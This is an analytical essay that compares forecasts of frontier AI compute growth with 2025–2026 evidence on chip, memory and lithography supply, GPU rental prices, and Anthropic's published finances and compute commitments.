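They never agreed on what the developer's share means. Nesov saw it as a ratio of two unrelated numbers that didn't affect what one company could spend unless it neared an extreme. That was reasonable in early 2025, when the leading developer used perhaps 5 to 10% of the world's AI compute, but it fits his own projection less well. A system that runs at 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second equals 15 million H100s, or 15% of the 100 million H100-equivalents that Dean forecast for the whole world at the end of 2027. If three companies each built one, they would need 45% of that stock for training systems alone. On these projections,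 the share would be approaching the extreme that Nesov set aside by 2028. Judging how much room it still had to grow in 2026 requires estimates of who uses the world's chips.

### A year for every tenfold increase

Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, gave a third reason to expect slower growth, one that doesn't depend on how much money anyone has. They argued that larger projects take longer, and that investors will wait for the results of one project before they pay for the next.

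Few investors would spend a thousand times as much in one step, because the returns are too uncertain. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, chipmakers and investors reacted with disbelief. Investors prefer to pay for something up to ten times larger, then sell the resulting model and see what it earns. The lead time between the decision to invest and the finished product therefore determines how fast compute grows. By the paper's estimates, larger investments have longer lead times because each scale presents a new obstacle.

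| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have an existing chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

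Overall, each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the lead time. In September 2025, Epoch AI valued OpenAI's compute at more than $15 billion and estimated that it was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2030. Accounting for the longer lead times delays it to about 2035.

The delay reaches five years because it accumulates over successive rounds of investment, even though fewer than two tenfold steps separate $15 billion from $1 trillion. Suppose that OpenAI invests in rounds, each 2.2 times as large as the last and each taking a year under the old conditions. A factor of 2.2 is about a third of a tenfold step, so each round has a lead time four months longer than the one before. The five rounds therefore add delays of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, for a total of 60 months.

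The length of the delay is sensitive to how much lead times grow with each tenfold increase. Second and Ho's main estimate is a year, but in their caveats they consider that the growth might be "4 months instead of 8 months". With four months, the same calculation gives a delay of only about 20 months. They also point out that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years, and that a developer can apply for permits before it has the money. They limit the claim to a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the developer moved chips from other work.

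So far the forecast has been too pessimistic. It started from an annual compute bill of about $13 billion in mid-2025 and, assuming lengthening lead times, implied about $29 billion near the end of 2026, but OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* now estimates that spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, both faster than the 2.2-fold rate that Second and Ho expected to decline. Construction times haven't lengthened as they feared either. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Second and Ho had cited Meta's Hyperion as an example of a long wait, with more than 1.5 gigawatts due in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI later projected that it would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028.

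None of this changes the last row of the table. The purchases of 2025 and 2026 didn't require new factories, but any that do will face the lead time of four to five years. Investors also seem to have stopped waiting for the returns on one project before starting the next, which removes the feedback the argument depends on. They could start waiting again after one bad year.

### The forecast in which the money arrives

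Dean wrote his compute forecast for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. He describes chip supply the same way as the commenter who argued against Nesov, but explains in more detail where the 1.65 comes from. Dean thought silicon wafers would not limit supply, because AI had used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023 and would need no more than about 40% by 2027. He identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks. He expected capacity for both to double every year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make.

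The world would therefore have 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and the leading developer would be using 15 to 20 million of them. It would spend $100 billion on compute in 2027 and take in $140 billion in revenue. It would finish a training run of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in March 2027.

Up to 2028, this forecast hardly differs from Nesov's. Both have the leader's compute growing about 3.5-fold a year. Dean also expected growth in chip production to slow after 2027, from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25, as wafers became scarce. Combined with his factor of 1.35 for better chips, that would make the world's compute grow about 1.7-fold a year. But he assumed that revenue would keep up with costs, while Nesov's slowdown assumes that it doesn't. The slowdown in chip production also matters little in the scenario, because by then AI systems are improving algorithms faster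 than chip production could grow. Dean described his production and distribution estimates as informed, and the later parts of the forecast as far more dependent on the scenario.

His informed parts have held up well.

| Quantity | Dean, April 2025 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 15 to 20 million |
| Leader's average compute in 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 1 million | about 1 million (OpenAI) |
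| Leader's compute cost in 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI's cloud bill) |
| Leader's compute cost in 2026 | $30–40 billion | $50 billion (OpenAI's plan) |
| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

The range for the world's stock comes from two Epoch AI estimates. The lower is 15 million H100-equivalents, from January 2026, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The later one is about 20 million. The average for OpenAI is the midpoint of Epoch AI's estimates for the beginning and end of the year. Dean put growth in world production, measured in H100-equivalents, at 2.2- to 2.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI now measures 2.5-fold.

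The last row is the exception. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, Grok 4's, used about an eighth of the compute Dean expected by February 2026. Nesov has since guessed that the leading models of 2026 took about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a quarter of his own forecast for that year. The money and chips arrived more or less on schedule, but developers used most of the chips for other work, so the models were smaller than forecast.

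Nesov has changed his timetable accordingly and now expects runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP on 10-gigawatt systems in 2031. From 10<sup>27</sup> in 2026, that is 2.9-fold growth a year. The endpoint is close to his original one (5 × 10<sup>28</sup> in 2028, followed by three years of 1.4-fold growth, gives 1.4 × 10<sup>29</sup>), but the path is flatter, with no sudden break in 2028. He does think growth in model size is already slowing. On his rough figures, the total number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, rose tenfold in the year to 2026. The next tenfold increase will take two years, and the one after that four.

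### What to look for by 2028

Growth in 2027 will do little to show which forecast is right, because in all of them except the lead-time argument, the leader's compute rises steeply until then. The forecasts differ in what stops the growth, and signs of that should appear before the slowdown.

| Forecast | Evidence for it by the end of 2028 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov: budgets run out | A developer has a training system of about 15 million H100-equivalents, revenue levels off near $100 billion a year, and orders for 2030 are no larger than for 2028 | Orders keep multiplying although revenue has levelled off, or compute keeps growing threefold a year on flat budgets |
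| Supply side: chips run out | Growth in new AI compute falls from 2.5-fold a year towards 1.6, while buyers still have money and chip prices rise | Production keeps growing 2.5-fold with the spare factory capacity used up |
| Second and Ho: projects take too long | OpenAI's compute grows less than 2.2-fold a year, and new sites take three years or more | Gigawatt sites still take under two years and spending still triples |
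| Dean: revenue keeps pace with cost | About 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2027, and a developer with revenue near $140 billion that year | The stock or the revenue falls well short |

Nesov's forecast applies only if revenue is weak, so strong revenue would not refute it. The forecast would be wrong if spending stopped growing but compute growth did not slow to about 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year, or if investors kept multiplying budgets without commercial success to pay for them. The second could happen for a year or two, and from the outside it would look much like the boom.

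Nesov's 2028 system is already in some doubt. Hyperion, the largest site that Epoch AI projected for January 2028, would have a quarter of the compute that system needs. The seven-month doubling would give about 5 million H100-equivalents by that month and 16 million by the end of the year. Known plans are therefore somewhat behind the trend, though companies may still announce larger ones or combine several sites for one run. In the discussion under his post, Nesov already thought a single developer's site in 2028 was more likely to be 2 gigawatts than 5, with the larger sites following between 2029 and 2031.

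Chip prices would be the best way to tell which of the two main views is right. If developers run out of money first, chips will go unsold and get cheaper, but if the world runs out of chips first, developers will bid prices up even while chip engineering improves.

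## 2025 and 2026: how chip generations and shortages limited developers

Serving large models depends on chips' memory and the connections between them, as well as their speed. Two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore be able to offer models of very different sizes. Forecasts based on operations per dollar leave out this difference because they treat two chips of the same speed as interchangeable.

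### Why memory limits the size of a model

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the parameters they need from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore process many users' requests together, so the chips can read the parameters once for all of them. Each user also needs memory for a *KV cache*, the stored intermediate results for the text so far. Serving a model cheaply requires enough memory for all its parameters and the caches of many users.

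That room has to be within one group of tightly connected chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave rough connection speeds in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same group, and about 100 gigabytes a second between racks. If a model doesn't fit in one group, its chips have to exchange results over the slowest links for every token and spend much of their time waiting.

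Patel's interviewer gave the example of a model with 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 5 terabytes, and the users' caches might need another 5. One rack of 72 Blackwell chips can hold both. Nvidia's older servers connect only eight chips each, and holding the same data would take 16 servers of H100s.

Even a mixture-of-experts model needs all its parameters in memory, because the next token may use any of them. Nesov points out in *model size scaling in 2023 2031* that most of the cost of a token comes from the active parameters and the cache. Developers can therefore add inactive parameters without raising that cost much until the model no longer fits comfortably in memory, and he expects them to add about that many. With ten times the memory, models might grow tenfold too.

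The table uses Nesov's memory figures. The third column assumes, as in the example, one byte per parameter and half the memory for caches.

| Connected group | Fast memory | Model that fits (parameters) | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia server, 8 chips (H100, H200 or B200) | 0.6–1.4 TB | 0.3–0.7 trillion | by 2025 |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 6 TB | 3 trillion | by 2025 |
| Google Trillium TPU | 8 TB | 4 trillion | by 2025 |
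| Nvidia rack, 72 chips (GB200 or GB300) | 14–20 TB | 7–10 trillion | 2026 |
| Google Ironwood TPU, smallest pod, 256 chips | 50 TB | 25 trillion | 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, 576 chips | 150 TB | 75 trillion | late 2028 to 2029 (forecast) |

Google connects up to 9,216 Ironwood TPUs, its own AI chips, in a single pod. Every chip in an Nvidia rack can send data directly to every other chip in the rack, while a TPU connects to six neighbours and has to pass data through them to reach the rest. Google's pod has far more memory than an Nvidia rack, but communication between distant chips is somewhat slower.

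A new system also takes about two years to be deployed at large scale. Nvidia released the 72-chip rack in 2024, but cloud companies did not build it at gigawatt scale until 2026. Nesov attributes the delay to the limited capacity of factories and construction crews. The first fifth of the systems may be running many months before most of the others, and that fifth is enough to train a model but not to serve it to hundreds of millions of people.

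### Did OpenAI's models stay small?

In late 2025 Nesov predicted from these figures that OpenAI would have to keep GPT-5 as its main model until it had enough 72-chip racks, in mid to late 2026. OpenAI depended on Nvidia, while Google and Anthropic could already serve larger models, with several trillion parameters, on TPUs and Trainium. OpenAI might release a bigger model sooner, but only with high prices or strict usage limits. He expected that Ironwood would then let Google and Anthropic move to tens of trillions of parameters, and that OpenAI would fall behind again until late 2028 or 2029 unless it got TPUs or another alternative at gigawatt scale.

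The first part fits what outsiders could see. In March 2026 Patel said that Google's Gemini Pro was the largest model in regular service at any major developer, bigger than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or Anthropic's Opus. GPT-5.4 had fewer active parameters than GPT-4, and OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5 followed in April at a higher price. Nesov thought it was about the size of Opus and that OpenAI had needed the new racks at Abilene to train it. If so, OpenAI caught up at the early end of his window or slightly before it.

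By then Anthropic had a more expensive model, Mythos, priced at $25 and $125. Nesov expected the price to fall to about $10 and $50 by the end of 2026, when more Ironwood pods and newer Nvidia racks would be running.

This test is limited because developers don't publish parameter counts. Nesov inferred sizes partly from prices and partly from the hardware each company had, so his estimates can't independently confirm that hardware set the sizes. Price is also a poor guide to size because profit margins and serving methods vary. Another method estimates size from how many obscure facts a model can reproduce, since the number of facts a network can store rises in proportion to its parameters. It put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, which would just fit in the larger of the 72-chip racks, but that figure is in doubt.

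The prediction of a second lag, lasting until 2028 or 2029, has not yet been confirmed or ruled out. A fair test may never be possible, because OpenAI is adding chips from AMD and Amazon.

Smaller models also weren't necessarily worse. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) judged GPT-5.5 materially better than every other model at some tasks, even though, on Nesov's account, OpenAI's hardware had held back the size of its models. This was a review by SemiAnalysis staff, not a controlled comparison, but it counts against treating memory as decisive for capability.

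### DeepSeek and the case for small models

One reader objected that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had served its V3 model without large groups of connected chips. DeepSeek's technical report described a minimum deployment of 40 servers with 320 chips in total. If those chips were H800s, a version of the H100, they would have about 25.6 terabytes of memory combined. Clever engineering had apparently compensated for the small servers.

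Patel gave a smaller figure for DeepSeek's service, 160 chips, but agreed that DeepSeek split one model across all of them. He said that for DeepSeek's model and Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, at 100 tokens a second, Blackwell systems performed about 20 times as well as Hopper systems (the generation that includes the H100), although the difference in raw speed would suggest two or three times. He attributed most of the gap to networking and memory. So the objection rules out a strict limit on model size, but not a limit on what a developer can serve quickly and cheaply. The performance gap is presumably smaller for work that can run slowly.

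Patel thought reinforcement learning was a more important reason for small models than memory. Developers now rely heavily on this method, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each attempt by a 5-trillion-parameter model takes five times as much compute as one by a 1-trillion-parameter model. Even if the larger model learns twice as much from each attempt, it needs 2.5 times as long to learn the same amount. The smaller model can therefore start helping researchers build its successor sooner. Patel said this favours small models whatever the hardware.

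His own example of Google suggests that hardware still matters. He said Google can use a thousand chips in one group to speed up reinforcement learning, and its nearly uniform fleet of TPUs lets it tune everything for one large model. Anthropic has to divide its work among several generations of Nvidia, Amazon and Google chips. Both explanations therefore predict that the company with the largest connected groups of chips will run the largest models, so Gemini Pro's size isn't evidence for one over the other.

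### Logic chips, memory and power

Even a rich company couldn't always buy the chips it wanted. According to Patel, Google agreed in 2025 to supply Anthropic with about a million Ironwood chips. Demand for Google's own models jumped soon afterwards, and Google asked TSMC to make more chips. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could add perhaps 5 to 10% for 2026. Patel pieced this story together from supply-chain data and called it his own narrative. Google had enough money, so chip production was the limit in this case. Nvidia had an advantage because it had placed firm orders earlier.

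Patel described three limits on supply.

**Logic chips** are the processors that do the calculations. By early 2026 Nvidia was TSMC's largest customer, and Patel thought AI could take little more capacity from phones and personal computers. New chip factories take two to three years to build, less than the four to five that Second and Ho allowed. Data centres take far less time, and Amazon has finished one in as little as eight months.

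Memory was getting scarce even faster. Manufacturers lost money on it in 2023 and stopped building factories, shortly before models that reason at length began to need much larger caches. By March 2026 the price of ordinary memory had tripled to about $12 a gigabyte, which added roughly $100 to the cost of an iPhone. Patel expected prices to double again and new factories not to help much until late 2027 or 2028. He estimated that memory made up about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026.

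AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which stores only a third to a quarter as much data per silicon wafer as ordinary memory. Making one gigabyte of it therefore means making three or four fewer gigabytes for phones and laptops. Developers can't simply switch to ordinary memory, because a chip has limited space along its edges for connections. One stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory delivers at most 0.13 terabytes a second through the same width of edge, which would leave most of the processor idle.

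Patel worried least about power. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, but a data centre can also run on ship engines, converted aircraft engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. These cost more, but doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 only from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. Patel considered skilled labour a serious constraint because large sites need thousands of electricians and plumbers, though he expected factories to take over more of the assembly.

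### The machines that make the chips

Patel argued that by 2028 or 2029 the shortage would move to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It can build about 70 a year, perhaps 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030. Production can't grow faster because ASML's suppliers depend on small numbers of highly specialised workers.

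His estimate starts from one gigawatt of data centre filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. That takes about 55,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, each of which goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, or 1.1 million passes. The memory and the other chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

> passes per machine: 75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 a year
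>
> machines per gigawatt: 2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4, or about 3.5
>
> ceiling in 2030: 700 machines / 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year

The 700 machines are the 250 to 300 already installed plus those ASML will add. Three and a half machines, which together cost $1.2 billion, support a data centre that costs about $50 billion.

The ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year assumes that every machine is used to make AI chips. The world was adding only 20 to 30 gigawatts a year when Patel spoke, so reaching the ceiling by 2030 would require growth of 1.6 to 1.8 times a year, not counting improvements in computing per watt. By the same arithmetic, the machines installed today could already supply 70 to 85 gigawatts a year, about three times the current supply for AI. The number of machines grows only about 1.26 times a year until 2030, so the supply for AI can grow faster than that only if more of them are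 diverted from making chips for phones, computers and other products.

That rate is almost the same as the one Dean and the commenter under Nesov's post expected. They thought chip production would grow by a factor of 1.25 to 1.3 a year once AI had used up the spare capacity. They didn't count lithography machines to reach that estimate, so Patel's figures lend it some support.

Patel left out several things that could raise the ceiling. ASML's machines keep getting faster, and memory makers hope to stack cells vertically, which would produce more memory per pass. His interviewer also pointed out that companies had got around earlier bottlenecks by using inferior substitutes, and suggested making AI chips in older factories. Patel thought this possible if compute became valuable enough, but chips made with the older process would lose much more performance than their raw speed suggests. His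 firm sells supply forecasts to chipmakers and investors, which gives it a reason to take shortages seriously but also some of the best data on them.

### Better chips, more expensive hours

Rental prices showed the shortage most clearly. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour in 2024. Patel reasoned that if companies could have bought as many new chips as they wanted, the price would have fallen to about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, because each generation provides more computing per dollar. Instead, developers were signing two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. When newer chips are scarce, the rental price of an old chip depends on the value of the work it can do, and better models let an H100 do more valuable work than it could three years earlier.

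In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and suspected that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the main cause. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*, from around the start of December, reported increases of 20 to 70% over the past year. *AI* (2026), in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, cited Axios figures showing that H100 rental prices had also risen over the year at neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips.

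Meanwhile, chips kept offering more performance for the money. Epoch AI's estimate, still the newest, is that price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. That is consistent with Patel's rule of thumb that every two years Nvidia's performance rises three- or fourfold while the price rises by 50 to 100%, which works out at a 1.2- to 1.6-fold improvement a year. Older estimates were 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year, but they measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rate has changed. A trend that includes Rubin would be better evidence. Nvidia began shipping Rubin in August 2026, but Patel didn't expect very large volumes until 2027.

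These figures are based on purchase prices, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. If the rent on a chip rises 30%, a dollar buys 23% less time on it. A developer with an old fixed-price contract avoids the increase, but anyone adding capacity pays it. In early 2026, shortages therefore offset part of the gain from better engineering. Peak speed also doesn't reflect improvements in memory and networking, so Blackwell was a bigger advance for serving large models quickly than 1.49-fold a year suggests.

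### Unsold servers

In late November 2026, the chip market seemed to shift suddenly from shortage to excess supply, as The Information reported in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews relayed details of the report in *AI算力市場變天？*. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40% in a few weeks. The head of another such company, Featherless AI, had signed three- to five-year leases on Blackwell chips for up to 20% less than the October average. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

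SpaceX also cut its rental price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to SemiAnalysis research that Sen reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reported that five weeks earlier, Musk had told investors that companies of every size were pressing SpaceX to rent them more compute. The cut brought small customers closer to the bulk rates that Anthropic and Google already paid, so part of it was a reduction in the premium that small customers had been paying.

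Anthropic also declined to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX then offered to others at around $5 an hour, 23% below the recent market price of $6.53. Even the reduced price was about twice the highest H100 rent Patel mentioned in March, although the H200 has more memory and the contracts may differ. Anthropic had recently taken other spare capacity from SpaceX, so giving up these chips doesn't necessarily mean it wanted less compute. It may have given them up partly because H200s normally come in eight-chip servers, which are poorly suited to very large models.

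Other figures showed a much smaller change. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B200 without a long contract fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, then recovered slightly. On 4 December, *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網, relayed a TechCrunch report that three price-index providers still saw fairly stable rents. But those indices mostly cover neoclouds, not the hyperscalers that account for most demand. The steepest declines come from a few private deals in a market where most prices are secret.

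Some developers had rented more computing capacity than they needed. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said AI startups were quietly trying to rent out capacity they had leased. If some companies have idle chips while others still want more, the problem may be how chips are distributed rather than a lack of overall demand.

The reported causes also make this a poor test of whether developers have run out of money. The Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), named a new American export order, higher financing costs and delays in building data centres. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explained that restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips could free capacity for American developers. That would move existing chips to other users without shrinking anyone's budget. Higher financing costs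 support the view that money is the limit. Building delays can leave servers unsold while compute remains scarce, because chips need a building and power to run. The delays also suggest that Patel worried too little about construction.

In early December 2026, the supply of small clusters probably exceeded demand. Demand still seemed to exceed supply for the large clusters that frontier developers need, though the main evidence is a statement by Musk, who rents out such clusters, that their prices were rising. A few weeks of falling prices after a year of increases don't yet amount to a glut. Rubin's effect on rents in 2027 should make it clearer whether the shortage is ending. It will be over if H100 rents then fall towards the $0.70 that Patel calculated for a world with plenty of new chips.

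## 2026: what the developers' accounts show

Until autumn 2026, none of the leading standalone developers had published its accounts, so anyone testing whether money limits frontier developers had to rely on leaks and outside estimates. Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October, when it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results on 2 November and listed on the Nasdaq later that month. OpenAI put off its own listing until 2027, so researchers still have to piece together its finances from press reports.

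### Revenue, compute and a misleading loss

Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported $16.3 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in those six months.

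The table adds figures from four sources. *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (Observer, 2026) gives the 2025 compute bill, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the second-quarter bill. The third-quarter results come from *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

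| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | –$8.1 billion | $0.63 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | –$1.7 billion | $1.40 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | $2.08 |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | –$0.6 billion | $1.72 |

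Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter. In the third, its revenue rose 47% but its compute bill rose 77%, and it lost money again. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, the company mainly blamed $5 billion of capacity it had secured through short-term commitments, which cost far more than multiyear contracts.

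Headlines focused on the much larger net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half. Of that, $72.4 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, an investor might lend $1 billion with the right to take a fixed number of shares instead of repayment. If those shares rise in value to $3 billion, the company must record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid nobody anything. Anthropic's charges of this kind were $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. They grew because investors valued the company more highly each year.

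Anthropic's entire compute bill was about a ninth of its half-year loss, so Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* can't be right to attribute the loss largely to the cost of computing power. The operating result and cash flow are better guides than the loss to how much compute Anthropic can afford. Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier, though NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* notes that the timing of receipts and payments explains part of the improvement.

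### From revenue to chips to models and back

If finances decide how fast a developer advances, revenue should pay for compute, compute should produce better models, and better models should bring in more revenue. Anthropic's accounts make it possible to check these steps.

Most of Anthropic's compute goes towards better models. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026 and free access cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the compute bill, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. The equivalent figure a year earlier was $1.20 billion.

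Customers have only recently begun to pay for that research. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept 2 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. On revenue of $1.16 billion, that left less than $25 million towards $1.20 billion of research compute. A year later it kept 66 cents, or almost $11 billion in all, which more than covered the $5.93 billion. (Salaries and other costs still pushed the company into a small operating loss.)

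Anthropic also orders compute before it earns the revenue to pay for it, unlike in the simple loop. It says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must have ordered much of the compute it used in spring 2026 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Its revenue for all of 2024 was about 7% of its compute bill for that one spring quarter. Investors made up the difference because they expected the revenue to come later. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, more than six times what customers had paid it since the start of 2023.

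By mid-2026 Anthropic had more money than it could quickly turn into compute. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, yet it wrote in the prospectus that customers wanted more than its compute could supply. In a September draft seen by Reuters, it also told investors that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to say it lacks supply rather than demand. But Anthropic also paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term capacity, which supports the claim because it would hardly have done so if it had chips to spare.

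This weakens the view that finances are the binding constraint. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't have grown without its investors. By the summer of 2026, another $10 billion in cash would have changed little in the short run, whereas $10 billion more of chips already running would have let it serve more customers or do more research. Money still let Anthropic outbid others for capacity that was available immediately.

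The companies that sell the compute are also part of the loop. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent chips to it, resell Claude and compete with it. Microsoft does the same on a smaller scale. The three companies' cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the fees Anthropic paid to partners, including these three, rose by $2.7 billion.

Critics call such arrangements circular, because a supplier's investment can come back to it as rent. But this probably explains only part of the growth. Hindustan Times reported that Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, with up to $35 billion more promised on conditions. The total of up to $76 billion is about a third of the $231 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend with the two companies, so customers or other investors have to provide the rest.

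### Nearly $900 billion of commitments

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $417 billion to more than $900 billion. They differ because reporters counted different things and because Anthropic kept signing contracts between reports.

In late September Reuters reported a total of $518 billion from the confidential draft, made up of six items: $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31.4 billion to Microsoft, $161.2 billion in rent for chips leased under an arrangement with the chip designer Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for chips at Elon Musk's xAI, and about $20 billion for hardware from AMD. Anthropic said it would owe about 80% of the total whether or not it used the capacity. The first four items add up to about that share.

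Anthropic left the total blank in its October prospectus, so news organisations calculated their own. According to Bloomberg, as reported by Hindustan Times, the $417 billion figure covers agreements of one to 20 years that Anthropic had signed since the end of 2025. Forlini described it as a single deal signed on 31 December 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's commitments on that date, which were about $55 billion in minimum purchases and about $50 billion in leases that had not yet begun. Forlini then added $125 to $150 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic expects to use from 2028 to 2031, for a total of $542 to $567 billion.

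Tom's Hardware listed the named deals individually. Seven of them total $637 billion, including what is now up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceX, xAI's new owner, and about $86 billion for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Adding AMD and the later Google-designed chips brings the total to between $782 billion and $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* pointed out that MarketWatch's similar total of $807 billion mixed firm commitments with possible spending.

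The amended prospectus finally gave an official number.

| Reported total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements signed since the end of 2025 |
| $518 billion | Six partners in the September draft, including capacity Anthropic can cancel |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus Google-designed chips for 2028 to 2031 |
| $637 billion | Seven named deals, some at their maximum value |
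| $782–807 billion | The seven deals plus AMD and the chips for 2028 to 2031 |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, without the chips for 2028 to 2031 |
| Over $900 billion | Probably the $895.4 billion, rounded up |

The official total leaves out the later chips, so the closest comparison is with the seven deals plus AMD, which add up to about $657 billion. At least $238 billion must therefore come from agreements that Tom's Hardware didn't list. Some of these must be very long, because every listed deal with a stated end date finishes by 2036, while the official total runs to 2045. They probably include leases for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic. If the chips for 2028 to 2031 also go ahead, Anthropic will have to pay just over $1 trillion.

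If its business slowed, Anthropic could escape some of these commitments but not all of them. The three big cloud contracts set minimums of $276.2 billion in all. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay any shortfall under the Amazon contract when it ends. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still owe the other $30 billion. It can cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. The SpaceX deal, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, is the most flexible because Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice after early 2027.

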